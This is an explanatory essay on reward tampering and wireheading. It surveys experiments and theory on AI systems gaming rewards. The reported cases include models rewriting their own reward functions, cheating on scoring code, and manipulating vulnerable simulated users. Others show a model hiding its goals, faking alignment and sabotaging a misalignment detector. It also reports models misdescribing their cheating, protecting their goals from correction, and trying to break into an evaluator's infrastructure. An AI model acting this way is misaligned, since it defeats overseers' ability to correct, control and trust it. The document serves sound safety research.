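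In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models that learn to game their training environments go on to tamper with their own reward. They trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to their own reward function. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some models rewrote the function without being trained to, in less than 1% of trials. Neither retraining them not to game the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

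Turner reports that the model tampered in 8 of 33,000 trials and takes this low rate as support, since Anthropic had been nudging the model towards tampering. The experiment does seem to be evidence against a strong drive for reward in that model. It also shows that a model can go from gaming to tampering without being directly trained to tamper. But it can't show why the model tampered in those few trials or, because the environments were artificial, how often an ordinary model would tamper.

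Other researchers deliberately give a model the means to tamper. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a testbed in which the model can write to the environment that evaluates its code, so it can make the evaluator give high scores to wrong solutions. The paper states that developers don't normally set up coding systems this way, and that restricting the model's permissions would be simpler than the remedy it studies. Such a testbed is useful for watching tampering develop, but the rate of tampering in it doesn't indicate the rate elsewhere.

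Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested something closer to Cohen's card in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted a set of small grid worlds from earlier safety research into text. In one of them, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also reach a spot from which all the tomatoes look watered. The observed reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and a hidden score counts those that are watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

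This gap looks like a small version of the magic box problem, but the models had no reason to treat it as one, because the prompts gave them the grid, their identity and the available actions without mentioning the goal or how the reward worked. A model that reaches the spot by accident gets the same scores as one that goes there to deceive itself. Good hidden scores can also mislead. In the same study, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score in a test of whether agents resist being switched off, because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

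Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The gap between observed and hidden reward grew because the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward before finding a safer one. Reward alone therefore did not lead them to the intended behaviour. The training runs did not include the tomato world, so they can't show whether training teaches a model to interfere with its own observations.

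### Misleading the people who rate

When people supply the reward, a model can influence it without touching any code. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval and asked people to check the models' answers within 3 to 10 minutes. The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

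The result separates approval from correctness and shows that training followed approval, but it does not show that the models wanted approval. If confident, well-organised wrong answers get good ratings, training will strengthen whatever produces them, just as it strengthens trash-collecting in Turner's robot. A network could learn to write such answers without any notion of a rater.

Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by other AI models helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

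A model can treat the 2% differently only if it detects something about the person whose rating it will get. That is closer to tracking the source of the reward, but it still falls short of a general desire for reward. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how easily the same tactics would work on real people. It does show that average ratings are a poor safeguard, because a model can manipulate one user in fifty and still get excellent ratings overall.

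### How often current models cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the set-up of a task. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating and correctly identified this behaviour as not what users wanted, so the exploits did not come from misunderstanding users' wishes.

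Instructions against cheating made little difference on one task that METR tested. The model cheated in 80% of runs without any special instruction, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to "reward hack", and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended (METR's figures, reproduced in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

The models understood what people meant well enough and cheated anyway. This weakens the hope, which a value learner might encourage, that an AI that understands what people mean will do it. But the results don't establish that the models were pursuing reward, because training that had often rewarded shortcuts could produce the same behaviour as a habit.

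Some later cases are far more serious. Rogero describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. For over two months before that, models in training at OpenAI had been exploiting an internal system to pass messages, and they eventually gained control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses after a crash revealed them, and continued training. Because the models were succeeding while they exploited the system, training was reinforcing the exploitation.

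The attack on Hugging Face is an extreme form of gaming a test, since the models seem to have been trying to get the answers rather than change the scoring rule. They found several ways to do this that their designers had not anticipated, which fits Cohen's assumption that agents with enough options will find unanticipated ways to reach their goals.

Three recent sets of tests show how much models differ. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI, a British government institute, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in simulated environments. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates from the 25 reward-hacking scenarios in the public Frontier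 Hazard Tracker, run by the AI security company Gray Swan.

| Tests | Lowest cheating rate | Highest cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
| CheatBench | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Grok, 78% |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

The rates can't be compared across rows. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, for example, was 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios. But the differences within each row are informative. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, have a large influence. Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities "many times a day in ordinary work", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes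 tasks points to larger problems*.

One incident in AISI's tests came closer to tampering. A model given a task that AISI had misconfigured and made unsolvable ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. According to The Decoder, AISI thought the attempt might have worked against weaker security. The models' reports on their own conduct were also unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

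A cheating rate of 0.8% is good for users, but it does not show what goal the model is pursuing. A model whose goal is to do the task honestly will rarely cheat, but the same is true of a model whose goal is a high score and which has learned that graders now punish cheating. Demski's point applies here again: feedback that gives honest work the highest reward rewards both models equally.

### The same rewards with a different explanation

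Anthropic published an experiment in November 2025 in which it changed how a model understood its rewards. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with imagined criminals, hide its goals and pretend to be aligned, none of which the researchers had trained it to do. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chats, but not in programming.

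The researchers then varied the instructions the model saw during training. When the instructions permitted reward hacking, the model still learned to hack, but it showed much less deception and sabotage. When the instructions strictly forbade hacking, it showed more of both. This is likely because a model that hacks with permission learns to follow odd instructions, whereas hacking against orders teaches it to defy people.

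The experiment supports part of Turner's case, because the effect of a reward depended on the model's reasoning when it earned the reward. It also fits Cohen's claim that rewards leave the goal ambiguous. The same kind of reward for the same kind of cheating led to quite different behaviour in other situations, depending on the text that accompanied the reward. The experiment doesn't show that either version of the model pursued reward for its own sake.

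### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model follows its grader or its developers, researchers need cases in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Telling the model about such a conflict does not work well, since it may treat this as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. They trained one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

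The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
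|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted something else. To check whether later versions simply absorb documents more thoroughly, Højmark and colleagues also ran coding tests with documents about other pairs of authorities, neither of which was the grader. Sensitivity to those documents stayed flat or changed comparatively little during training, while the tendency to side with the grader rose. They also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to reward hack. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the reward-hacking version.

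This experiment bears most directly on the dispute. Demski's argument implies that training cannot penalise a model for tracking its grader, and here training made the model more likely to do so. The results also count against the idea that a network trained on tasks will come to care only about the tasks. However, the model had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues found the increase only on some coding and alignment tasks.

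The late version of o3 does not meet Turner's conditions for a reward optimiser. In the promise task, the grader rewarded finishing the work, so the model never had to choose between reward and the task. It also did not try to alter how the grader worked. It may not even have valued the grader's approval for its own sake. A model that wanted to protect some other goal from retraining would also seek that approval, and the method cannot distinguish between these motives.

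## Judging futures by the values and beliefs the AI has now

Even if feedback cannot teach an agent to separate a reward signal from what it stands for, designers can change how the agent uses the rule that produces the signal. Suppose a gardening AI contains a scoring program that takes a description of a plot and returns a number from 0 to 10. The AI could predict which number the program will return after each possible plan and pick the plan with the highest predicted number. Alternatively, it could use the current program to score the plot it expects each plan to produce.

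Both methods give the same answer about ordinary gardening, so if planting roses would lead to a 6, the AI expects a 6 either way. They give different answers about the plan "rewrite the program so that it always returns 10, then plant nothing". An AI that predicts the program's output expects a 10, so it rewrites the program. An AI that runs the current program on a description of the resulting bare soil gets a 0, so it plants the roses instead.

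Running the current program on imagined outcomes is called current-function evaluation. To write it in symbols, let R(s; Θ) be the reward for a state s of the world when the reward function has the settings Θ. At time k, a standard reinforcement learner maximises the expected sum of

R(S_t; Θ_t)

over all future times t, where Θ_t stands for whatever the settings will be by then. An agent that uses current-function evaluation maximises the expected sum of

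R(S_t; Θ_k)

so it applies today's settings to every future state, including states in which someone has changed the settings.

Abram Demski compares this to the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" is about the word. A standard reinforcement learner maximises whatever "the function in the utility module" refers to, so it can gain by replacing that function. The repaired agent maximises the function that is there now. The same issue arose with the sealed letter, since an AI could gain by forging it only if V referred to whatever the paper said at the time of judgement.

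Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calls the problem this repair solves the "easy problem of wireheading". Designers who keep the standard agent have to penalise every way of interfering with the reward circuits, and they can't list them all in advance. Changing how the agent evaluates plans removes the incentive to interfere. The "hard problem" remains when the function is supposed to track how much a person likes the result, because the agent can then manipulate the person instead of the function.

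The idea predates Demski's name for it. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, traces it through Dewey's paper on value learners to 2005 work by Nick Hay, and argues that human brains work more or less this way. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses himself as an example. He expects becoming a methamphetamine addict would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he judges that future by what he cares about today.

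### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it gets for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which assigns every possible outcome the maximum utility.

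Whether the AI types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the function it will have then, so it types the command. A "realistic" agent judges by its current function and foresees that a new function would make it stop trying to win. That future scores low by its current function, so it does not type the command. An "ignorant" agent also judges by its current function, but it plans as though changing its goals would not affect what it does later, so it has no reason to type the command or to avoid typing it.

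Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal plan for a realistic agent leaves its goals essentially unchanged, even if the agent could make any change at any time. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that at least one optimal plan does this, but that is less reassuring because an agent might follow a different optimal plan. The stronger proof also does not require the utility function to penalise self-modification. Designers might not want such a penalty, because it would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way.

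The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in realistic agents. This seems right if the function is the one people want. But a realistic agent protects whatever function it has, even from people trying to correct a mistake in it.

### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* has a small test case for this. An agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the agent observes the reward

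(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

The designers mistakenly set the function to reward rocks instead of diamonds at the start. A user stands on one tile, and if the agent passes over it, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The grid also has a tile for each setting, which switches that setting between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on it.

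The paper analyses this with causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's choices, its rewards and everything else that matters as points joined by arrows. An arrow means that one thing affects another or, if it points to a choice, that the agent knows about the first thing when choosing. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its choices, through that thing, to a reward. Even when there is such a chain, the diagram alone doesn't show whether the agent has a reason.

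A standard agent's action affects the settings, which affect its next reward. It therefore does best by switching both settings to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area.

Current-function evaluation cuts that chain, but the agent's goal now changes whenever the settings do. It might spend the morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon pushing them out. This is called time-inconsistency, and designers can build the agent either to plan around it or to ignore it.

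An agent that plans around changes predicts that new settings would alter its later actions and therefore the outcomes, which it judges by its present settings. It can gain by protecting those settings, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores changes picks each action as if it would always pursue its present goal. In its planning, later settings don't affect its rewards, so it neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles that switch the settings. It walks past the user, the user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

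Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. When the agents have finished pushing, they get the following rewards at each step:

| Agent | In the goal area | Observed reward | Reward people intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current-function, plans around changes | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-function, ignores changes | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

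By the standard people care about, the agent that protects its function does even worse than the one that tampers.

The two current-function agents treat the user differently because they predict different outcomes on the direct route past the user. Suppose that route would leave 20 steps after the goal area is finished, and a detour would leave 18. Under the present settings, each of those steps scores 2 with the rocks in the goal area and −1 with the diamond there. The agent that plans around changes expects the user to correct it on the direct route, after which it would put the diamond in the goal area. It scores that route as 20 × −1 = −20 and the detour as 18 × 2 = 36, so it takes the detour. The agent that ignores changes expects to gather rocks on either route. It scores the direct route as 20 × 2 = 40 and the detour as 36, so it takes the direct route.

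The agent that ends up doing what people want therefore does so because of a false prediction and a lucky layout. It does not seek correction, so if the user were not in its path, it would gather rocks indefinitely. An agent that treated the user's preferences as a hidden fact worth learning would go and find the user.

Which kind of agent is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes to the function or about being unable to change it themselves. They may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. According to the paper, some variants of SARSA, which updates on the action the agent actually takes next, may plan around changes to the function, while Q-learning, which updates on the action the agent currently rates highest, may ignore them.

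Designers could also reward the agent for accepting corrections. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a reward function under which taking an action and accepting an update always earns more reward than taking the same action and refusing the update. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect, so changing the goal cannot raise that reward. The paper proves that this removes the agent's incentive to modify its goal or the way the goal is evaluated. It adds that other reward functions that make an agent accept corrections do not generally rule out reward tampering, since the agent might tamper through channels not designed for updates.

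### Three assumptions behind the result

The results for current-function agents depend on three assumptions, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes as easy to miss without a careful causal model.

The reward function has to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it. An agent negotiating with someone who can inspect its code might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate, because their cooperation would score well by its present function. An agent that ignores future changes to its goal still has this incentive. Developers inspect and test their AI systems and use what they find to decide what to do with them, so privacy may be the hardest of the assumptions to satisfy.

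The function also has to be *uninformative*, meaning that the agent can learn nothing from the settings about how the world will behave. If the user would react to a change in the settings by revealing something useful, such as where more rocks are, an agent that plans around changes may alter its function to see the reaction. An agent that ignores changes does not need this assumption, provided it plans as if it would never see its future settings.

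Finally, the function has to be *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not its own future settings. If it also gave a point for every day on which the agent's reward function fit on one page, the agent would have a reason to shorten the function, even though it was judging the future by its current function.

If all three assumptions hold, an agent that plans around changes may have a reason to preserve its function, but not to alter it. An agent that ignores changes has no reason to influence its function.

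### Delusion boxes

Current-function evaluation protects the rule that judges outcomes, but not the information that goes into the rule. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski imagines teaching an AI to build bridges by training a network to recognise bridge-building on camera. The AI could play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The current network would give that video a high score, so judging by the current function would not prevent this.

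Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a general form of this problem. They asked which kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes.

A reinforcement learner programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let p be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying the box is worth at least p × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, if we generously assume that the agent would get perfect rewards in a world with no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

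p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns an average of 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. An agent that explores its surroundings can become as confident as it needs to be.

Three other kinds of agent show that the problem is not confined to reward:

- A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations match a goal, and prefers to reach it sooner, with the value halving at every step. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2³ / 2¹⁰, or about 0.8%.
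- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting what it will observe. It programs the box to show something monotonous.
- A knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It avoids relying on the box, because the output of a program it wrote itself has little to teach it.

The Gödel machine is an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, but does so only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Its designer, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had it judge rewrites by its current utility function, and may have been the first to adopt that repair. Ring and Orseau note that the machine would still use the box. The box already satisfies the utility function, so the machine doesn't have to rewrite that function.

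*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the delusion box as a variant of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

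Giving the reward function its own sensors as a precaution can make tampering more attractive to the agent. An agent that shares its only sensors with the reward function has some reason to keep them clear, since it needs them to find its way around. But if the reward function has its own camera, the agent can blind that camera and still see where it is going.

### Scoring the world-model instead of the camera

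Hibbard proposed that an agent should score what it believes about the world instead of what it observes. He uses his own dogs as an example. He can't see them as he writes, but he thinks they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness as his mental model represents it. A film of happy dogs would change what he sees but not what he believes about his own dogs, so watching it would be no substitute for looking after them.

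An agent of this kind first learns a model q of its environment, then calculates the utility of a record h of its actions and observations as

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, P(z | h, q) is how likely the agent thinks that history is, and u_q(h, z) is how good it would be. The record has to include the agent's actions, because an agent that knows it has just taped a picture to its lens can work out that the diamonds in its view are fake.

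Hibbard tests the idea on an agent that has to guess the state of a switch. The switch holds its position for four steps and is then set at random to on or off. The agent scores 1 whenever its last guess matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it guesses right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. Using a delusion box to control what it sees would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

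The example works because the agent scores better when it knows more. Hibbard points out that in a completely predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing it, and so would neither gain nor lose by deluding itself. Hibbard acknowledges that the argument rests on examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid delusion.

In the grid with fake diamonds, an agent that scores its beliefs can do what people want. The agent's view starts out clear, and adding a fifth fake removes the other four, so keeping track of the real diamonds' locations helps a model predict future observations. If no observation could distinguish real diamonds from fakes, training the model to predict observations would not encourage it to represent the difference, and the reward function would have nothing to refer to.

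Scoring beliefs also creates a problem, because the score depends on how the model stores them. Suppose the agent's model stores a belief as two numbers, first the probability that the diamond is in the goal area and then the probability that it isn't. The function gives 10 times the first number. If the agent is 90% sure that the diamond is there, the model stores (0.9, 0.1) and the function gives 9. Now suppose further training makes the model store the same two probabilities in the opposite order. The agent is still 90% sure, but the model stores (0.1, 0.9) and the function gives 1. To raise its score, the agent now has to take the diamond out of the goal area. Its values have reversed, even though neither the world nor its belief about the diamond has changed.

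An agent that plans around changes will foresee this and may try to prevent its model from changing, perhaps by resisting training that would make the model more accurate. It could instead ensure that the function changes to match any change in the model. That requires a translation between the old model and the new one, which Peter de Blanc's method for changes of ontology tries to provide. An agent that ignores changes will not interfere with its model, but someone still has to update the function, or the agent will pursue the reversed goal.

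A function could avoid this dependence on the model's code by scoring the full record of actions and observations. In principle, such a function can always prevent delusion if some fixed course of action reliably completes the task. In the fake-diamond grid, it could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks right and stops. But a designer who knew the right actions that precisely could program the agent to follow them. A useful function would have to recognise success even when the agent achieved it in a way the designer had not thought of.

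Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out how an extremely general agent could pursue utilities of this type in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward, and replace the reward with a utility function over whole histories. One of their reasons is that AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards people gave it, so letting people specify its goal directly would be useful.

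An optimal plan provably exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events further in the future make less and less difference to total utility. Without this condition, there may be no best plan. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but at every step it would do better to wait one more.

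Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions partway through a history, so the agent needs a way to value histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter consider treating the break as the agent's death, which means giving a utility to the shortened history. They also consider treating it as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst possible continuation. Their results show that people could give such an agent a very wide range of goals, but don't determine which goal to give it.

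### A correct function to start from

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states that its methods do not settle how to specify a good reward function. In the grid, the agent that ignored changes gathered diamonds because a user was ready to supply the correct settings, but nobody has comparable settings for human values.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) try to turn current-function evaluation into a working algorithm, which also needs a good starting point. Their agent decides which of its experiences to learn from. When a reward differs noticeably from its prediction, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies by its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from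 it would lower the score.

They tested this on a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learner pursued the rocks, while the modified agent rejected the experiences that would have taught it to do so. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the modified agent performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

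If the agent misjudges the value of any plan by at most ε, accepting one experience can make its true performance at most 2ε worse than it would otherwise have been. The bound applies to each decision separately, so losses could still add up over many decisions.

The agent gets its initial estimates from experiences with no reward hacking in them. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues produced these by removing the switch, or whatever else made hacking possible, which they could do because they knew what it was. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the hack. In the tomato-watering world, where the agent can make every tomato look watered, the researchers gave it a model of the world that the illusion did not affect, so it had both correct beliefs and correct values to judge by. An agent that had learned to value rocks from its early experiences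 would use the same test to reject lessons about diamonds.

Learning the function from labelled examples does not remove the difficulty, even if the function scores the agent's world-model. Demski's point about feedback also applies to labels. In the bridge example from *Stable Pointers to Value II*, "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" fits the labels at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More negative examples can't rule out the first concept, because it already excludes anything people label as negative. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, which would require the AI to explain its own concepts in terms that people understand.

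Even a correct function may not be safe if the AI can't compute it. Demski imagines an AI whose function is whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't simulate this society, so it has to reason about what the society would decide. If the AI works out that the society would build a copy of it, and that the copy could take over, it may choose to be the sort of AI that takes over and settles on easy goals. The function is inside the AI, as the repair requires, but the AI's choices still affect the function's output.

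Some researchers hope to apply the same repair to the hard problem by replacing the function with a person. The AI would judge a plan by what the person thinks of it now, instead of by what it predicts they will think after it has carried the plan out. A plan to flatter a garden's owner into giving a 10 would then fail, because the owner would object to it now. Byrnes compares this to someone who admires an honest friend and wants the friend's approval, but wouldn't lie to get it because they can imagine what the friend would think of the lie.

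A real person can't inspect the millions of plans that an AI might consider, so the AI would need a learned imitation of the person. The imitation may be wrong in cases that nobody has checked. It would also be limited by what the person knows, and the person may have no idea whether a plan that uses an unfamiliar nanotechnology technique is good. Byrnes says he does not know whether these problems have a solution.

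## Human preferences as the hidden cause of the evidence

In direct learning, an AI judges outcomes by what people actually want, which it treats as a fact it can never observe. A letter, a button press or an answer is only evidence about that fact. In the notation used for current-function evaluation, the agent maximises the expected sum of

R(S_t; Θ*)

where Θ* stands for the settings that match what people want. A direct learner has only a probability for each possible value of Θ*, which it updates as evidence comes in.

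### Why faking the evidence gains nothing

Suppose the owner of a garden wants either roses or beans, and the AI thinks the two are equally likely. Planting the right one scores 10 and planting the wrong one scores 0. If the AI asks, the owner names the right plant 90% of the time, so asking and then obeying has an expected score of 9. Forcing the owner to say "roses" would tell the AI nothing about which plant the owner wants, so planting roses would still have an expected score of only 5.

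*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes this argument in general terms with causal influence diagrams. The owner's answer affects what the AI plants, which in turn affects the garden. Every chain of arrows from the evidence to a reward therefore runs through one of the AI's later actions. The AI can benefit from evidence only by making better choices after seeing it, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make that evidence more informative about Θ*.

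The argument needs versions of the three assumptions behind current-function evaluation, and each can fail in an ordinary garden:

- The evidence affects the world only through the AI's actions. This fails if the owner's answer also goes to a nursery, which delivers whatever the owner names. The AI might then change the answer to get the plants it expects to need.
- The evidence is informative only about preferences, and not about how the world will behave. This fails if an owner who wants roses is likely to plant some, because the answer then helps to predict what will be growing next month.
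- The reward does not depend on the evidence itself. This fails if the owner cares about having said yes before anyone digs up the lawn.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing any design of this kind by asking whether the AI would benefit from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. A direct learner would not press it to get easier answers, since those answers would not be evidence about Θ*. According to the post, however, practical approximations can bring the incentive back. If an AI scores its actions by the utility function it expects to have at some later step, after people have updated it, the AI can gain by changing the people.

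### Interrogating the owner

An AI that seeks better evidence may get it in ways people would hate. Suppose the AI could raise the accuracy of the owner's answer from 90% to 99% by questioning them forcefully all night. Asking would then be worth 9.9 instead of 9, so the AI would interrogate them unless it expected the interrogation's downsides to outweigh the gain of 0.9. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this danger, but its argument does not rule it out, because the interrogation makes the evidence more informative.

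The owner presumably objects to being interrogated, and that objection is part of Θ*. But the AI can only weigh that objection using its current estimate of Θ*, which may be poor early on, when information is most valuable. Even a good estimate might not protect the owner if the answer affected millions of people.

### Goals as hypotheses about something outside the AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out the design in which programmers' talk of "Friendliness" is only a clue to the AI's goal, and called it "external reference semantics". Yudkowsky compared three ways in which an AI could understand its goal:

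- "Achieve whatever my concept of Friendliness contains." The AI can succeed by putting something easier into the concept.
- "Achieve this list of things." Like a current-function agent that plans around changes, the AI won't change the list, but it won't let its programmers change it either.
- "Achieve the thing outside me that this list probably describes." The AI accepts a correction because the correction tells it more about that thing.

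Under the third reading, the AI has a reason to stay in contact with its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of meeting the AI's current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of achieving Friendliness. If the AI cut itself off from its programmers, it would lose its best chance of finding out what was wrong with the description.

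The programmers' silence can also be evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 90% confident that an act is friendly. The programmers say nothing after about 20% of friendly acts, but after only 9% of unfriendly ones, because they are more likely to remark on bad behaviour. Silence therefore raises the AI's confidence to 95.24%, while hearing the programmers call the act friendly raises it to 99.86%.

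Yudkowsky warned that an AI could appear to work this way without doing so. If its so-called probabilities are just weights that go up and down with certain signals, those signals are its real goal, and it will try to control them.

A young AI's trust in its programmers is also circular, since it believes they are reliable because they told it so. Yudkowsky thought this was harmless if the programmers really are reliable, but the circularity limits how much they can make the AI trust them. If the AI reads about human nature and concludes there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers overstate everything, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8%. A deliberate lie would do more damage than an honest mistake, because people who lied about one thing might also have lied about how to detect lies.

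### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human can see. The robot must infer θ from the human's actions. It does not adopt the human's desires as its own, so if it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it learns to fetch coffee for them.

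Researchers now call this an assistance game. Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example. A person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would take this as a sign of a real preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

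A robot that assumes people always take the best action for themselves would misread this person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared simulated demonstrators in a navigation task, using 500 random sets of preferences. Robots learned more from demonstrators who chose their routes to teach than from those who collected as much reward as possible.

The theory assumes that both players know the initial probability of each θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the human can then work out what the robot believes, and that the human's best action depends on that belief. Few people could do this calculation for a real AI.

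Assistance games have also been hard to solve at a realistic scale. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), several earlier experiments used about ten or fewer possible values of θ, small grids, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated rounds. But even with better algorithms, designers have to assume how a person's actions depend on θ before the robot can learn anything.

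### The rule that links preferences to behaviour

To learn from an answer, a direct learner needs a rule that gives the probability of that answer for each possible Θ*. It can't learn this rule from examples, because each example would have to include the person's true preferences, which nobody has observed. Designers therefore have to supply the rule.

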